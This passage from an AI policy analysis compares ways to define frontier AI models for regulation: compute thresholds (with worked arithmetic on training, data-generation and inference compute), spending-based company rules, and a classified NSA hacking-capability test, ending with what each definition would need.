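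Other operations are harder to classify. Suppose the company behind the reasoning model spent 7 × 10^25 operations running an older model to write its training data. With that included, the total is

4 × 10^25 + 7 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26,

and the reasoning model becomes a frontier model. California's definition doesn't mention the making of data, so either reading is possible. Similar doubts arise when a run fails halfway and the company restarts it from a saved copy, or when an experimental stage of training turns out to achieve nothing. If three states answer such questions differently, the same model could be a frontier model in one of them and not in another, despite their identical wording.

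Computing in use is the largest gap, and it is growing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026) estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity as a whole grew 2.6-fold. Legislators might be tempted to add this computing to the total, but that wouldn't work. Suppose the reasoning model has 400 billion parameters and uses about two operations per parameter for each token it produces. A million tokens of reasoning then take

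2 × 4 × 10^11 × 10^6 = 8 × 10^17 operations,

which is one fifty-millionth of the computing used to train it. Counting the operations behind one answer would therefore make no difference. Counting those behind every user's answers would make a difference, but it would pick out popular models rather than dangerous ones.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Another response is to regulate companies instead of models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) offers a sample rule that covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Ball co-wrote it before joining the White House's science and technology office.

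Some argue that some of the worst risks don't come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It might run a hundred small models together as one powerful system. Rules about models also have to define when a modified model counts as a new one, which is difficult because developers constantly adjust and combine models. A company could instead report regularly on new capabilities in anything it is training, storing or using.

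Spending also reveals work that a single training run does not. Epoch AI found that final training runs account for only a small part of what developers spend on computing for research and development. At the Chinese developer MiniMax the share was about 12% if its Hailuo models are left out, similar to OpenAI's. If the start-up in the example has a similar ratio, its $134 million run implies research computing of

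$134 million ÷ 0.12 ≈ $1.1 billion.

The start-up would then be just over Ball and Ramakrishnan's limit if it spent the money within one year. The company that developed the reasoning model would almost certainly be over it too.

The state laws already combine a model threshold with a revenue test, and Ball and Ramakrishnan describe similar mixtures as a sensible intermediate step. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added the revenue test to exempt small start-ups, but it also exempts a low-revenue start-up that is spending a billion dollars of investors' money on AI. The FRONTIER Act's spending tiers would cover such a start-up.

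In July 2026 Lawfare described another company-based plan, which executive branch officials were considering. All frontier developers would have to follow the rules of a self-regulatory organisation, with appeals to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. The plan would still need a definition of a frontier developer.

One objection to spending limits is that a company could divide its research among subsidiaries, each below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that so few companies are at the frontier that such an arrangement would be easy to notice. California's law already counts affiliates' revenue, as JD Supra's *California SB 53* explains.

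A harder objection to answer is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies well behind the frontier. The maker of the distilled model has $5 million in revenue and would fall below any company threshold that also spared ordinary start-ups. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. They suggest investing heavily in making critical infrastructure more resistant to attack, and argue that the leading companies would need special rules anyway.

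They also expect a spending limit to need less frequent updating than a compute threshold. This is doubtful, because Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year, almost as fast as the training compute of leading models. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent $433 million in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A spending limit does have the advantage that cheaper chips don't make it easier to reach.

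### The secret capability test

The classified test measures a dangerous ability directly, regardless of how the model acquired it, but *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) limits the test to hacking.

The result also depends on the test conditions. The reasoning model may fail to find a flaw in a program in ten minutes but succeed if the testers give it a day. A developer that doesn't know the conditions cannot predict the result. The model's score may also rise after release, when someone connects it to better tools, so a result from June may be out of date by December.

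Developers have little chance to contest a designation. Breaking Defense (2026) points out that they can stay out of the voluntary early-access arrangements but cannot opt out of being assessed. The government may also decide not to tell them the result. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that the director of the NSA, an intelligence agency, makes the final determination, rather than a civilian body such as NIST. A company that thought the NSA had made a mistake could not examine the test or sue under the order.

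Some secrecy is reasonable because realistic hacking tasks might help criminals, but the government could describe the threshold in general terms without revealing the tasks. Secrecy also makes claims about the system hard to check. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group ARI, asserts that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". This claim goes beyond the two publicly known interventions from June, but outsiders can't confirm or refute it.

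Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that any trigger based on dangerous properties, even a public one, gives companies a reason not to look for dangers, because finding one would bring them under regulation. The order reduces this problem because the government runs its own tests, but a developer still chooses whether to submit a model before release. According to Epoch AI, open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capability in October 2026, so the government has little time between the first covered model and a similarly capable one that anybody can download.

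### What each definition would need

Before anyone can keep the compute threshold accurate, legislators have to decide what it is for. President Biden set it at 10^26 in October 2023. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability each year, then a threshold meant to cover the same ability three years later should have fallen to

10^26 ÷ 2^3 = 1.25 × 10^25.

If it was meant to stay level with the largest training runs, which have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, it should have risen to

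10^26 × 5^3 = 1.25 × 10^28.

These two thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand. The lower one would cover every model in the example except the distilled one, and the higher one would cover none of them. A law meant to limit danger needs the lower threshold, while a law meant to cover only the most advanced developers needs one closer to the higher figure. A threshold fixed at 10^26 will not serve either purpose for long.

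Kumar and Manning examine a threshold that rises as the largest training run grows, covering models within a factor of ten of that run. Their median forecast is that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. But regulators can apply it only if they know the size of the largest run. If that is Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26, the threshold is 5 × 10^25 and covers the start-up's model, but if the forum estimate of 1.3 × 10^27 is right, the threshold is 1.3 × 10^26 and does not. The rule would need confidential compute reports from every leading developer and some way to verify them. Any compute threshold also needs clear rules for counting compute used to generate data and in failed runs, and a way to designate dangerous models below the threshold.

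The revenue test needs to become a spending test, with regular reviews of the threshold. Counting spending over several years, as the FRONTIER Act does, would also help keep a company from leaving and re-entering the category because of one year of low spending.

The government would need to extend the capability test to other dangers, beginning with biological weapons, set the reasoning time and tools that testers allow, and repeat the test as models and tools improve. It should also publish a general description of the threshold, tell each developer its result, and let a reviewer outside the NSA hear objections.

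Maldonado wants Congress to direct CAISI, the federal AI testing center, to develop one regularly updated definition based on dangerous capabilities. This would be a better guide to danger than the 10^26 threshold, but not every duty should depend on it. Regulators need basic information from developers before they know which capabilities a model has, and compute or spending is good enough for deciding who must provide it. A capability test is better suited to decisions about restricting a particular model, where a mistake does much more harm to the developer or the public.
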